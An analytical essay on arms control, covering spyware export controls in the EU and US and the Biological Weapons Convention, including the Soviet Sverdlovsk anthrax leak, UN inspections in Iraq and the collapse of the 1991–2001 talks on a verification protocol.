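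Companies can also move. After the controls came in, FinFisher reportedly shifted its spyware work to offices in countries outside Wassenaar, a practice that Korzak says some observers call "jurisdictional arbitrage". But Bromley and Maletta found that other companies stayed and complied, and one European maker of network surveillance systems saw advantages in being subject to the controls, including the chance of more support from its own government.

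Companies have less need to relocate within the EU. The EU requires a licence to send a short list of especially sensitive items from one member state to another, but the spyware entries aren't on that list. A company can therefore send its product to a second member state under lighter supervision. Each government also decides on its own export licences, and some grant them more readily than others. In 2022 Greece admitted that it had licensed Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. In 2019 the investment firm Novalpina Capital claimed that NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, had export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied it.

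Some sellers run the spyware on their own servers and have customers log in, so they never send the customer anything. Governments disagree about whether using software without downloading it counts as an export, and about who the exporter is, a question that also comes up when companies rent out AI chips. Export controls are even harder to apply to hackers for hire, who may break into an account themselves and hand over only what they find. India belongs to Wassenaar, but in September 2026 US lawmakers still asked the Commerce Department to blacklist Appin, an Indian company that a Reuters investigation had linked to hacking for hire, Techdirt reports. Since 2015, Germany has controlled technical support for surveillance tools already sold abroad, but the EU has not copied the rule.

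Governments also buy spyware themselves. In 2021 a group of news organisations reported that several EU states had apparently used Pegasus, and the European Parliament set up an inquiry. Its 2023 report found that some governments had broken EU law and had used spyware against critics and opponents for purely political reasons. Export controls could not have prevented this, since they don't govern use. The controls also depend on governments to license companies that their own police and intelligence services may be buying from. Members of the inquiry complained that several states had export procedures but didn't follow them. Export Compliance Daily (2023) quotes the criticism that the European Commission worked on a "presumption of compliance of governments, which doesn't work".

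### The EU tries again

The EU adopted a new dual-use regulation in 2021, after revising its export law for most of a decade. The regulation kept the Wassenaar wording in its control list and added Article 5, a "catch-all" clause for surveillance tools that are not on the list.

Article 5 defines these tools by their purpose. It covers items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Unlike the 2013 definition, this one doesn't depend on how a program normally runs, and it is closer to what Bratus and his colleagues had wanted. Such an item needs a licence if it may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

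An exporter's duty to apply for a licence can start in two ways. The authorities can tell the exporter that a particular sale needs one. Or the exporter can learn, through its own checks on the customer, that the tool is intended for one of those uses. It must then notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. A company selling a forensics kit to a foreign police force, for example, would have to look into what that force does with seized phones.

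By March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann had found no report of any government or company using the clause. They suggest its wording may be the reason, since a sale has to meet both the definition and the test of intended use. When the Commission was drafting guidance for exporters, the group CDT Europe identified another weakness, which was that a theoretical risk of abuse would not trigger the duty. The exporter, who profits from the sale, also has to find the evidence against it. The American exception for cybersecurity exports is stricter on this point, because exporters cannot use it if they have "reason to know" of an unauthorised use.

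In 2022 Britain extended its own catch-all to unlisted items intended for the armed forces, police, security services or intelligence agencies of countries under embargo, and added China to those countries. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used the extended control against exports of several kinds of surveillance technology. The British rule is simpler because officials can usually establish that a customer is a police force, while it is much harder to prove what the force intends to do. But the rule misses abusive governments that are not on the list of countries.

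The EU's human rights test also has a gap. It covers exports to armed forces, internal security forces and similar bodies, so a sale to a private company that runs spyware for a government may escape it. Before the regulation passed, industry and some member states narrowed it by resisting a Commission proposal to control biometric tools such as facial recognition. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) examined the regulation in practice and concluded that the EU was failing to prevent exports to governments that abuse rights.

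Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar has found it harder to agree on new entries, because Russia is a member and can block them. In September 2025 the Commission for the first time added items to the EU list that the international regimes had not adopted. This change may matter more than Article 5, since the EU could do the same for new kinds of surveillance tool.

### Targeting companies by name

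The United States instead restricted what others could send to companies it could not license. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the Israeli companies NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, along with one company from Russia and one from Singapore. Anyone sending listed companies goods, software or technology subject to US export rules needs a licence, and for NSO and Candiru the government presumes it will refuse, as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains. In 2023 the department added four companies from the Intellexa group, based in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia.

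This control cuts off supplies to the spyware maker but doesn't restrict its sales, so it doesn't depend on the maker's own government being strict. It also doesn't need a technical definition, because officials only have to identify the company. In 2024 the Treasury went further and imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa. The US government also restricted its own agencies' purchases of commercial spyware and refused visas to people involved in its misuse.

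Bromley and Maletta write that observers widely credit the US measures with significantly affecting the targeted companies, and cite a 2022 report on the drastic steps NSO took to survive. The effect is hard to isolate because NSO was also facing a scandal and a lawsuit from WhatsApp. Intellexa fared better than NSO, and in December 2025 Google's threat researchers concluded that it had evaded the restrictions and was still selling spyware.

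Later that month, the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of the seven people it had listed over Intellexa. One was a specialist in offshore companies, and another had been exposed as the true owner of the firm with the rights to distribute Predator. The Treasury called the move part of a "normal administrative process" (The Hacker News, 2025), and a US official told CyberScoop that the three had separated from Intellexa. In a letter that Senator Bennet's office (2026) released in February, five Democratic senators objected that the administration had given Congress no justification. If the three did leave, lifting the sanctions gives others a reason to leave too, but the government has not published evidence that would show whether they did. The administration had kept at least part of the policy, rejecting NSO's attempt to get off the Entity List in May 2025.

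The episode shows a weakness of targeting companies by name. An administration can list a company in days without consulting industry or allies, but a later administration can remove it just as easily.

### The Pall Mall Process

The Pall Mall Process covers some of what Wassenaar leaves out. Its code of practice covers how governments buy and use hacking tools as well as how they export them. Officials involved have said they are also concerned about hackers for hire and the trade in exploits. Governments that endorse the code agree to license exports only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose, and to weigh the risk of repression. The code also calls for financial and travel restrictions on those responsible for misuse.

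However, the voluntary code doesn't define the tools it covers. By March 2026, 27 states had endorsed it, including the United States and Italy but not Israel or India. By SIPRI's count, 15 of the 43 spyware makers are in those 27 states, so the code covers a smaller share of the trade than the Wassenaar list does.

### Did the controls work?

Korzak calls the controls "inherently limited" because of the gaps in their coverage. Bromley and Maletta describe most of the same gaps but still credit export controls and sanctions with significant results.

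Much of the difference arises because Korzak assesses the Wassenaar list, while Bromley and Maletta also include American sanctions, which provide their clearest example of a company in trouble. Several of the other benefits Bromley and Maletta name are means of control: an agreed description of the most dangerous tools, records of who exports what, and a legal basis for prosecution. A government can have all of these and still license a sale to an abusive police force, as Greece and Bulgaria appear to have done.

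The evidence favours Korzak on the narrower question of harmful exports. The EU's refusals probably stopped some sales, and the blacklisting seems to have hurt NSO. But no one has shown that harmful exports fell overall, and the largest group of spyware makers works under looser rules.

EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. It argues that no safeguards can make spyware compatible with fundamental rights and wants the EU to ban its development, production, sale, export and use. Bromley and Maletta accept part of the criticism, since licensing a trade can make it look legitimate. A ban would also bind the governments that buy spyware, so enforcing it would require a way to detect breaches that those governments were hiding.

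## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

The kind of spyware ban EDRi wants would have to bind the governments that use spyware. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound governments in this way since 26 March 1975. Its 189 members have renounced an entire class of weapons, but no inspector has the right to check that they have complied.

### What the members promised

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons in war, so states could go on making and storing them. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) closed that gap in 15 short articles. Under the general purpose criterion in Article I, members may never make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and amounts that no peaceful purpose justifies. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile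 purposes.

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, but it is also used to treat muscle spasms. A clinic may therefore keep a few vials of it, while an army would struggle to justify a tankful. The treaty sets no numerical limit on how much a country may hold.

Members also had to destroy their stocks within nine months. They must not help anyone else get such weapons, and they must enforce the ban at home. Article X, which matters most to poorer members, promises "the fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A state can therefore be accused of breaking the treaty for refusing to sell a fermenter or for selling one to the wrong buyer.

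Two articles deal with suspected cheating. Article V commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem. Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, with "all possible evidence", and members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The accuser must gather this evidence without any right to enter the other country's laboratories.

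### A definition that has lasted and is hard to apply

Diplomats wrote Article I before anyone could edit a gene or build a virus from a printed sequence, and members have never had to amend it to keep up. In August 2026 the chair of the treaty's working group told delegates about recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. If someone made such a virus as a weapon, the 1972 wording would cover it. According to an article published by MP-IDSA (2023), an Indian defence institute, defining weapons by intent "future-proofed" the ban. By comparison, Wassenaar members took four years to fix their entry on intrusion software.

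The definition is weak because an inspector would often find the same equipment and microbes in a legal plant as in an illegal one. Anthrax is the clearest case. The vaccine that Soviet doctors gave to civilians in 1979 consisted of live spores of a weakened anthrax strain, so the factory that made it had to grow the bacterium in bulk and harvest its spores. A weapons factory does the same with a deadlier strain, then turns the spores into a powder or mist fine enough to reach the lungs. But an owner warned of a visit could remove the evidence of both the strain and the processing.

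Defensive research causes a similar problem. The treaty permits "protective" work, and a laboratory testing a gas mask or a vaccine against an airborne disease needs a small amount of the pathogen in airborne form.

### Why the treaty has no inspectors

Diplomats had long discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because a ban on them looked easier to get. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme the next year. His advisers doubted the military value of weapons that act slowly and unpredictably, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union held out for a treaty covering both kinds of weapons until 1971, then accepted one on biological weapons alone.

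Moscow had for years rejected inspections on its territory as a cover for spying. Western governments could have insisted on them, but doubted that inspections would work. The arms agreements that Washington and Moscow signed in 1972 relied on satellites, which can count missile silos but can't show what is growing in a tank. The United States was giving up its own biological weapons anyway, so it seemed to lose little by joining a treaty it could not check. The preamble describes the ban as a "first possible step" towards one on chemical weapons, which was signed in 1993 and provides for inspections.

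The reasoning had a flaw. It assumed that the Soviet leadership also thought the weapons were of little use.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of three "depositary" governments, which keep the treaty's official documents. In 1973, the year after it signed, its leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme. They set up Biopreparat, which worked on weapons under cover of a civilian drug and vaccine industry. Together with the military's own institutes, it eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

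Western governments got their first strong hint from an accident. In April and May 1979, people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a closed city of 1.2 million people east of the Urals that is now called Yekaterinburg. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace how the news got out. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report that October. This prompted American analysts to recheck their satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the spring, where they found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city.

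Moscow blamed contaminated meat, a plausible cover story because anthrax was common among livestock in the region and had killed animals there that spring. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American universities with a detailed account of 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths.

The Soviet explanation persuaded some able people, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. He reviewed the American intelligence for the CIA, doubted it, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. His scepticism was reasonable at the time, because the same agencies had accused Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and the evidence for that charge had proved weak. Without access to the city, neither side could prove its case.

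### What the study on the ground found

Meselson got permission to visit Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed, and his team worked there in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains how the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources: a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, interviews in the homes of victims and survivors, grave markers, hospital lists, and two local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

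The team knew the home and workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, living and dead, and mapped where each had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty of the 66 locations were in a strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip made it possible to date the exposure. They had attended army reserve classes beside Compound 19 that began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, so the exposure had to fall between those dates. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month, and bad meat would not have spread along the path of one day's wind.

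The researchers also estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. At a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, about 2 percent of the workers died. US military estimates suggested that inhaling 8,000 spores would kill half of all people. If so, and if some people are much more vulnerable than others, a dose of nine spores would kill 2 percent. A standard model of how a plume spreads implied that about four billion spores had to leave the compound for each worker to inhale nine. Another set of assumptions gave a figure 150 times higher.

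That range led to another argument, because such a small amount could have come from the defensive research that the treaty allows. Officials at the compound had said they were working on a better vaccine. American specialists thought the release must have involved pounds of anthrax, and one veteran of the old US programme recalled that he and his colleagues "hooted" at the estimate. The study established the source of the anthrax and the day of its release, but Meselson and his colleagues wrote that the activity at the compound "remains to be learned".

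Insiders supplied that answer. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had moved to the United States, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026), workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours.

### Defectors, Yeltsin and the visits that stopped

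Alibek was the second important defector. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had reached Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western agencies had suspected. Alibek later described Stepnogorsk, a plant in Kazakhstan that the Soviet Union developed to replace the production lost at Sverdlovsk. Its estimated capacity was 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. An American team could visit it in 1995 only because Kazakhstan had become independent.

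Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. As Russia's president, he told President Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true, and he said so publicly in May. He said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the deaths. He added that the head of the KGB had asked after the accident for the production facilities to be scrapped, but that the laboratories had just moved to another region. "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush," he said of the experts who had hidden the programme from him. He banned the programme by decree in April 1992.

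In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, civilian ones first and then military ones. A minister later told the UK Parliament that British and American officials had visited four Russian facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian teams made return visits, including to premises of the American drug company Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on terms for the military sites, and the visits stopped. Western officials have never inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories, including Compound 19, where Meselson's team had done no interviews either.

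The three governments had political goodwill, a confession and no need for anyone else's consent, yet they still did not gain access to the most important sites. By 1998 a Russian general was again denying the accident, telling a newspaper that his computer analysis pointed to sabotage intended to discredit the institute.

### Iraq: inspection without consent

Iraq is the only country that has faced thorough biological inspections, and it accepted them under coercion. It signed the treaty in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. Security Council Resolution 687 made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes. It also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspectors could go anywhere at any time and take away documents and samples. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the Council was satisfied,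 and the United States and its allies were ready to bomb it.

Getting an admission still took four years. Iraq said that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed, and the inspectors who visited could not prove otherwise. The evidence came from trade records, which showed that foreign suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of the nutrient mixture in which bacteria grow. Iraq's hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and the government could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. The next month a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads as well. It declared 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax and 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

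Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the weapons in 1991, but UNSCOM could not confirm this because Iraq had kept few records of the destruction. The unaccounted-for anthrax became one of the arguments for invading Iraq in 2003, and the search after the invasion found no stocks. UNSCOM had the strongest powers any inspectors have had, but it could more easily prove that Iraq had made the weapons than that Iraq no longer had them.

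### Declarations and a staff of four

Members have no comparable way of checking one another. They tried to add inspections to the treaty from 1991 until the effort collapsed in 2001, and their current talks have not yet produced an agreement. Since 1987 they have relied instead on yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, in which each government reports on its high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The Soviet Union joined the decision to start these exchanges while it was running Biopreparat.

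The declarations are not legally binding, and members disagree about whether they are obliged to make them at all. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 53 diplomats and specialists and a review of the filing record. Before 2021, no more than half the members filed in any year. In 2023, 104 filed, but only 31 of them made their declarations public. No one is responsible for comparing the declarations or looking for gaps. Shearer and colleagues conclude that the declarations have made no meaningful difference to confidence that members are complying.

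Participation has since improved. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), which collects the forms, reports that a record 113 members, or 60 percent, submitted them. Members set up the unit in 2006 to organise meetings and help governments with paperwork, and in 2022 they agreed to enlarge it from three staff to four. The body that polices the chemical weapons treaty has about 500 staff. The forms are useful to an honest government that wants to explain a new laboratory before its neighbours start to worry, but a government that wants to hide a laboratory can leave it out.

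### What happened when members complained

States have seldom used the convention's formal procedures. In 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1997, Cuba became the first country to call a formal meeting of members under Article V. It accused the United States of having dropped a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft the year before. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. The British chairman reported that the matter was too technically complex, and too much time had passed, to reach a firm conclusion.

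In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia called the second meeting over Ukrainian laboratories that had received American support. Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories did public health work, and the members again could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then made the first complaint ever under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

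Russia was seven votes short of the nine it needed, so the proposal would have failed even without the veto. Most of the Council would not vote for an inquiry on evidence that few found credible. But they also had no neutral report to consult, because the treaty has no staff who could have visited the laboratories and written one. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not to investigate suspicious laboratories.

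### Did the ban fail?

The case that the treaty failed rests on the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. The Soviet Union expanded its programme under the treaty for nearly two decades, and Iraq built one after signing it. An accident, a lost war and several defectors exposed these programmes, and the treaty's procedures played no part. The treaty may even have helped the Soviet Union, which could expect its rivals to have disarmed.

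Defenders of the treaty point to the states that never started biological weapons programs. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, accepts in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification. But he points out that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. Nine more states have joined since 2017, including Comoros and Kiribati in 2025. Israel is the most significant of the few states that have neither signed nor joined. Even violators have shown some respect for the ban. Moscow falsely blamed the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat instead of defending a right to the weapons, and in 2022 Russia presented itself as the treaty's enforcer.

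The weapons' own drawbacks may explain much of the restraint, which weakens this defence. Nixon gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty, for military reasons that would also have occurred to other governments. If a state never wanted anthrax bombs, its restraint is poor evidence that a ban works. Still, near-universal membership gives officials who oppose a biological weapons programme a legal argument inside their own governments, and makes it harder to recruit scientists and buy equipment openly. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* also distinguishes the strong norm from the weak institutions behind it.

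The ban has probably helped to keep undecided states from starting biological weapons programmes, but it did not stop a determined state. Members still cannot tell which states are determined to have these weapons, because the treaty gives nobody the power to inspect. In its 2024 report on arms-control compliance, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes, which both governments deny.

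## The failed attempt to add inspections to the bioweapons treaty

Between 1991 and 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to the treaty, which has none. The timing looked promising because the Cold War was ending, the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's biological weapons, and diplomats were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends international inspectors into chemical plants.

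The United States doubted from the start that any international body could verify the ban. In 1991, at the review conference that members hold every five years, it therefore blocked a proposal to begin negotiations. Ward (2004), a former deputy head of the US delegation, recalls in *The BWC Protocol* that the United States would agree only to a technical study.

The experts who carried out the study, known as VEREX, assessed 21 possible measures, from studying scientific journals and satellite pictures to interviewing staff and taking samples. In September 1993 they reported that combinations of these measures would help strengthen the treaty but that some of the technology was not ready, as Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) recount in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* Both sides could use this finding, because a measure can make a treaty somewhat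 stronger without being able to catch a government hiding a weapons programme.

President Clinton's administration, which took office in 1993, shared the doubts but thought that more openness might still deter cheating. In September 1994 the treaty's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty.

### What each side wanted

The group could start work only if everyone accepted its mandate, so the mandate combined the demands of different states. Western states wanted better declarations and ways to check compliance. Russia insisted on definitions of the treaty's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries, insisted on scientific cooperation and trade.

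Russia's demand threatened the treaty's general purpose criterion, which bans agents according to their intended use. In 1995 Russia proposed defining more than a dozen terms and fixing the quantity of each agent that a site could hold without suspicion. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty only because it didn't know what the words meant. Zelicoff, another member of the US delegation, argues in *An Impractical Protocol* that fixed quantities are meaningless for organisms that multiply. Russia also tried to limit investigations. It first wanted only the Security Council, where it has a veto, to authorise them, and later proposed excluding evidence from defectors, who had exposed the Soviet programme.

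Iran, India, Pakistan and China led the campaign on trade. They wanted to abolish the Australia Group, in which mostly Western states coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological goods. Under one proposal, a government that refused a sale would have had to defend its decision before a panel of experts and obey the ruling. Ward objects that a government could have won such a case only by revealing its intelligence sources. But the four countries could point to the promise in Article X. Zelicoff recalls that the negotiators spent as much time on trade as on measures against weapons.

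Western governments also disagreed with each other. The European Union wanted a close copy of the chemical weapons treaty, with broad declarations, random inspections and a large organisation to run them. US officials argued until 2000 about whether that model suited biology. Ward and Zelicoff both worked for the US government, so their accounts of other countries' motives call for some caution, but the working papers they cite contain the Russian and non-aligned proposals.

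By 1997 the group was negotiating over a single draft in which square brackets marked the disputed wording. Revill and colleagues counted more than 1,200 pairs of brackets still in the last version, from 2001.

### What the compromise would have required

On 30 March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, put forward a compromise text of his own. It would have created a permanent organisation and three kinds of obligation:

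- **Declarations.** Each government would list the sites most useful to a weapons maker, such as vaccine plants, high-containment laboratories and places that worked with listed pathogens, and describe their equipment. Many defence laboratories and most drug factories would be exempt.
- **Visits.** Inspectors would visit declared sites chosen at random. They could also make "clarification" visits to settle a question about a declaration, including whether a government had left a site out.
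- **Investigations.** A member could ask for a challenge investigation of a suspected attack, a suspicious outbreak of disease or a suspect facility. A simple majority of the organisation's 51-member council could block the request.

The visits were less intrusive than is usual in arms control. Inspectors could not take samples, and the host government decided what they saw. The host could take any measure it thought necessary to protect confidential information, but had to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way (Klotz, 2019).

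Investigations were the strongest part of the text. Rosenberg, who chaired a group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, argues in *Allergic Reaction* that under such provisions other states could have demanded an investigation of the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union would have had to admit the inspectors or openly break its obligations by refusing. Russia evidently saw the same possibility, since it wanted to remove investigations of disease outbreaks from the text. China supported the removal.

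### What the trial inspections found

Several governments tested the idea by sending teams to real sites, and came to opposite conclusions.

The United States ran mock inspections from 1994 to 1996 at vaccine plants, university laboratories and its own biodefence sites. The inspectors did not know the sites or their staff. According to Zelicoff, only investigations of a specific allegation of weapons use could settle whether a violation had occurred. The routine visits did harm, because inspectors left lawful sites less confident that the sites were lawful than when they arrived.

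Zelicoff gives three reasons. A vaccine plant does everything a weapons plant does except fill the weapons. Even small laboratories seldom keep one central record of their microbes, so their declarations contain mistakes that look like lies. And laboratories vary so much in how they store, handle and throw away microbes that inspectors have no normal practice to compare them with.

Other countries reported 12 trial visits during the negotiations, half of which involved more than one country or foreign observers. Rosenberg says the countries concluded from all 12 that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that sites could protect their confidential information. Austria's *Report on an international trial random visit* (1998) describes one held over two days that August. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also lists a German report on two more in 1999.

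Both sets of results came from governments with a position to defend. The American trials were probably the harder test, since the inspectors did not know the sites. But the United States submitted no official report of them to the negotiations. Zelicoff says one official on the National Security Council held back the results until late in the talks, so other delegations had little chance to examine the methods.

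The evidence favours the supporters of inspections on trade secrets, where they tested the risk directly, and the Americans on false suspicion, where their three reasons would apply to any country's laboratories. Neither finding shows how many cheats inspectors would catch, because a trial at a lawful plant gives them no violation to detect.

### Why most alarms would be false

The American worry about false suspicion is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, with numbers invented for the example, that five of the world's 10,000 plants able to make biological weapons are doing so. Inspectors visit every plant, recognise 60 percent of the illicit ones and wrongly flag 5 percent of the innocent ones.

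| | Illicit plants | Innocent plants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 9,995 |
| Flagged by inspectors | 3 | about 500 |
| Passed by inspectors | 2 | about 9,495 |

The inspectors raise about 503 alarms, of which three are correct, so a flagged plant has a 0.6 percent chance of being illicit. That is 12 times the chance before the visit, but the evidence is still too weak for anyone to act against a country. The two illicit plants that passed can now show a clean report.

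Zelicoff says the United States wanted any verification system to have at least a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation before anyone used the weapons. The hypothetical inspectors would meet that standard and still raise more than 160 false alarms for every true one, because the false alarm rate matters more than the detection rate when violators are rare.

In practice no organisation could visit 10,000 plants. If inspectors made 100 random visits a year (also an invented figure), they would enter an illicit plant about once in 20 years and recognise one about once in 33 years. They would also flag about five innocent plants every year.

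A second inspection would remove most of the false alarms only if inspectors made different mistakes the second time. They probably wouldn't, because a vaccine plant that resembled a weapons plant at the first inspection would still resemble one at the second. A different kind of evidence works better. In Iraq, records of imported growth medium gave inspectors evidence of a weapons program that they could not get by visiting the plant at Al Hakam.

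Inspectors could also start with fewer suspect plants. If intelligence narrowed the search to 50 that included all five illicit ones, the same inspectors would raise three true alarms and about two false ones. This is the argument for challenge investigations, which can begin only when there is a reason for suspicion. But they depend on a government that has the intelligence and is willing to use it.

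Supporters of random visits replied that a flagged plant need not face an accusation, because national intelligence agencies can use the flag to decide where to look. Visits may also deter cheating that they would never detect. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director, who argued that a government would ideally hide its weapons work inside a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment openly. If inspectors might visit that plant, the government would have to move the work to a secret site, at greater expense and with more risk of exposure. The example leaves out this deterrent effect, which could be large, but nobody has measured it.

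### The American rejection and the replies

On 25 July 2001, during the group's 24th session, Ambassador Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the chairman's text, even with changes. His main argument was that the protocol would not catch cheats, according to the State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001). He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and they kept changing. Any list of declared sites would be close to a random selection, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that list. Most visits would be in countries unlikely to be making weapons. The US government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information.

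Mahley's second objection was about biodefence. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and declaring all of it would show an enemy which diseases the country could not yet defend against. But exemptions wide enough to protect the programme would also let a cheating country hide work on weapons.

He also raised the issue of company secrets. A plant's size can reveal how much a firm expects to sell, and its layout how the firm keeps costs down. Firms would have to rely heavily on the protections in the text, but a firm that keeps refusing to show things looks guilty.

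Shortly before the speech, Rosenberg wrote that nobody had expected the protocol to catch every cheat. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the aim was greater openness, which could complicate cheating, and that the effect on American facilities should be manageable. Rosenberg also pointed out that the United States had caused many of the weaknesses it complained of. It had insisted on exemptions for biodefence, opposed requiring countries to declare production sites other than vaccine plants, and obtained the ban on sampling. Pearson, Dando and Sims argued in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001) that inspections had to be only one part of a "web of deterrence" that also included export controls, protective measures and a firm response to any attack.

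These replies show that the American position was inconsistent, but they don't show that a stronger text would have worked or answer the point about the number of sites. Some people outside the government took a middle view. Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther, in *A Tough Call*, thought the text would improve compliance among states that were willing to comply. James Leonard, a former US ambassador, told a House subcommittee two weeks before the speech that completing the protocol, despite its flaws, would make the United States safer (USINFO 2001).

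The speech ended the negotiations, but it is disputed whether they would otherwise have succeeded. Pearson and colleagues note that in the days before it, speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had backed the chairman's text as the basis for an agreement. But the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that some delegates suspected others of endorsing the text to "score cheap points" because they expected the Americans to reject it.

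Revill and colleagues write that other major powers shared the American concerns to some extent, and that most Western governments had already replaced the word "verification" with phrases such as "enhancing confidence" in compliance. China, Iran, Pakistan and several others had called in May for a return to the old draft with its brackets. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds, and Iran said there would be no protocol unless it was satisfied on trade.

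Ward concludes that the talks would have failed anyway. This conclusion favors his former employer, but it is plausible because the consensus rule allowed any one of these states to block the text. The United States ended the talks in July 2001 and rejected the whole approach, but it is much less clear that the United States prevented an agreement.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

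American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal their secrets. Chemical companies had faced the same risk a decade earlier and helped design the confidentiality rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Nikita Smidovich, who took part in the UN inspections in Iraq, said in an interview quoted by Revill and colleagues that chemical companies felt some "historical guilt" over their part in chemical weapons. Drug companies had no comparable history, and they never accepted proposals for intrusive inspections, especially routine ones.

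Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for. As Mahley explained, only a limited number of plants can economically make the chemicals for these weapons, and the chemicals are so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognisable equipment. The chemical treaty can therefore require governments to declare every such plant, and an undeclared one is suspicious. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological site could make a weapon. Ward adds that a few kilograms of an agent could sicken or kill thousands of people, that the equipment might fit in one room, and that a state need not keep a stockpile, because it can grow the agent from a starter culture within days. Inspection has since become harder. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, written for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) warn that a threat could come from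 a network of small laboratories with AI design tools and benchtop DNA synthesisers.

Drug companies also had more to lose from a single visit. Rosenberg says they worried most about their proprietary strains, the microbes they breed to make a product. Microbes reproduce, so a competitor who got a tiny sample might be able to grow the company's most valuable asset.

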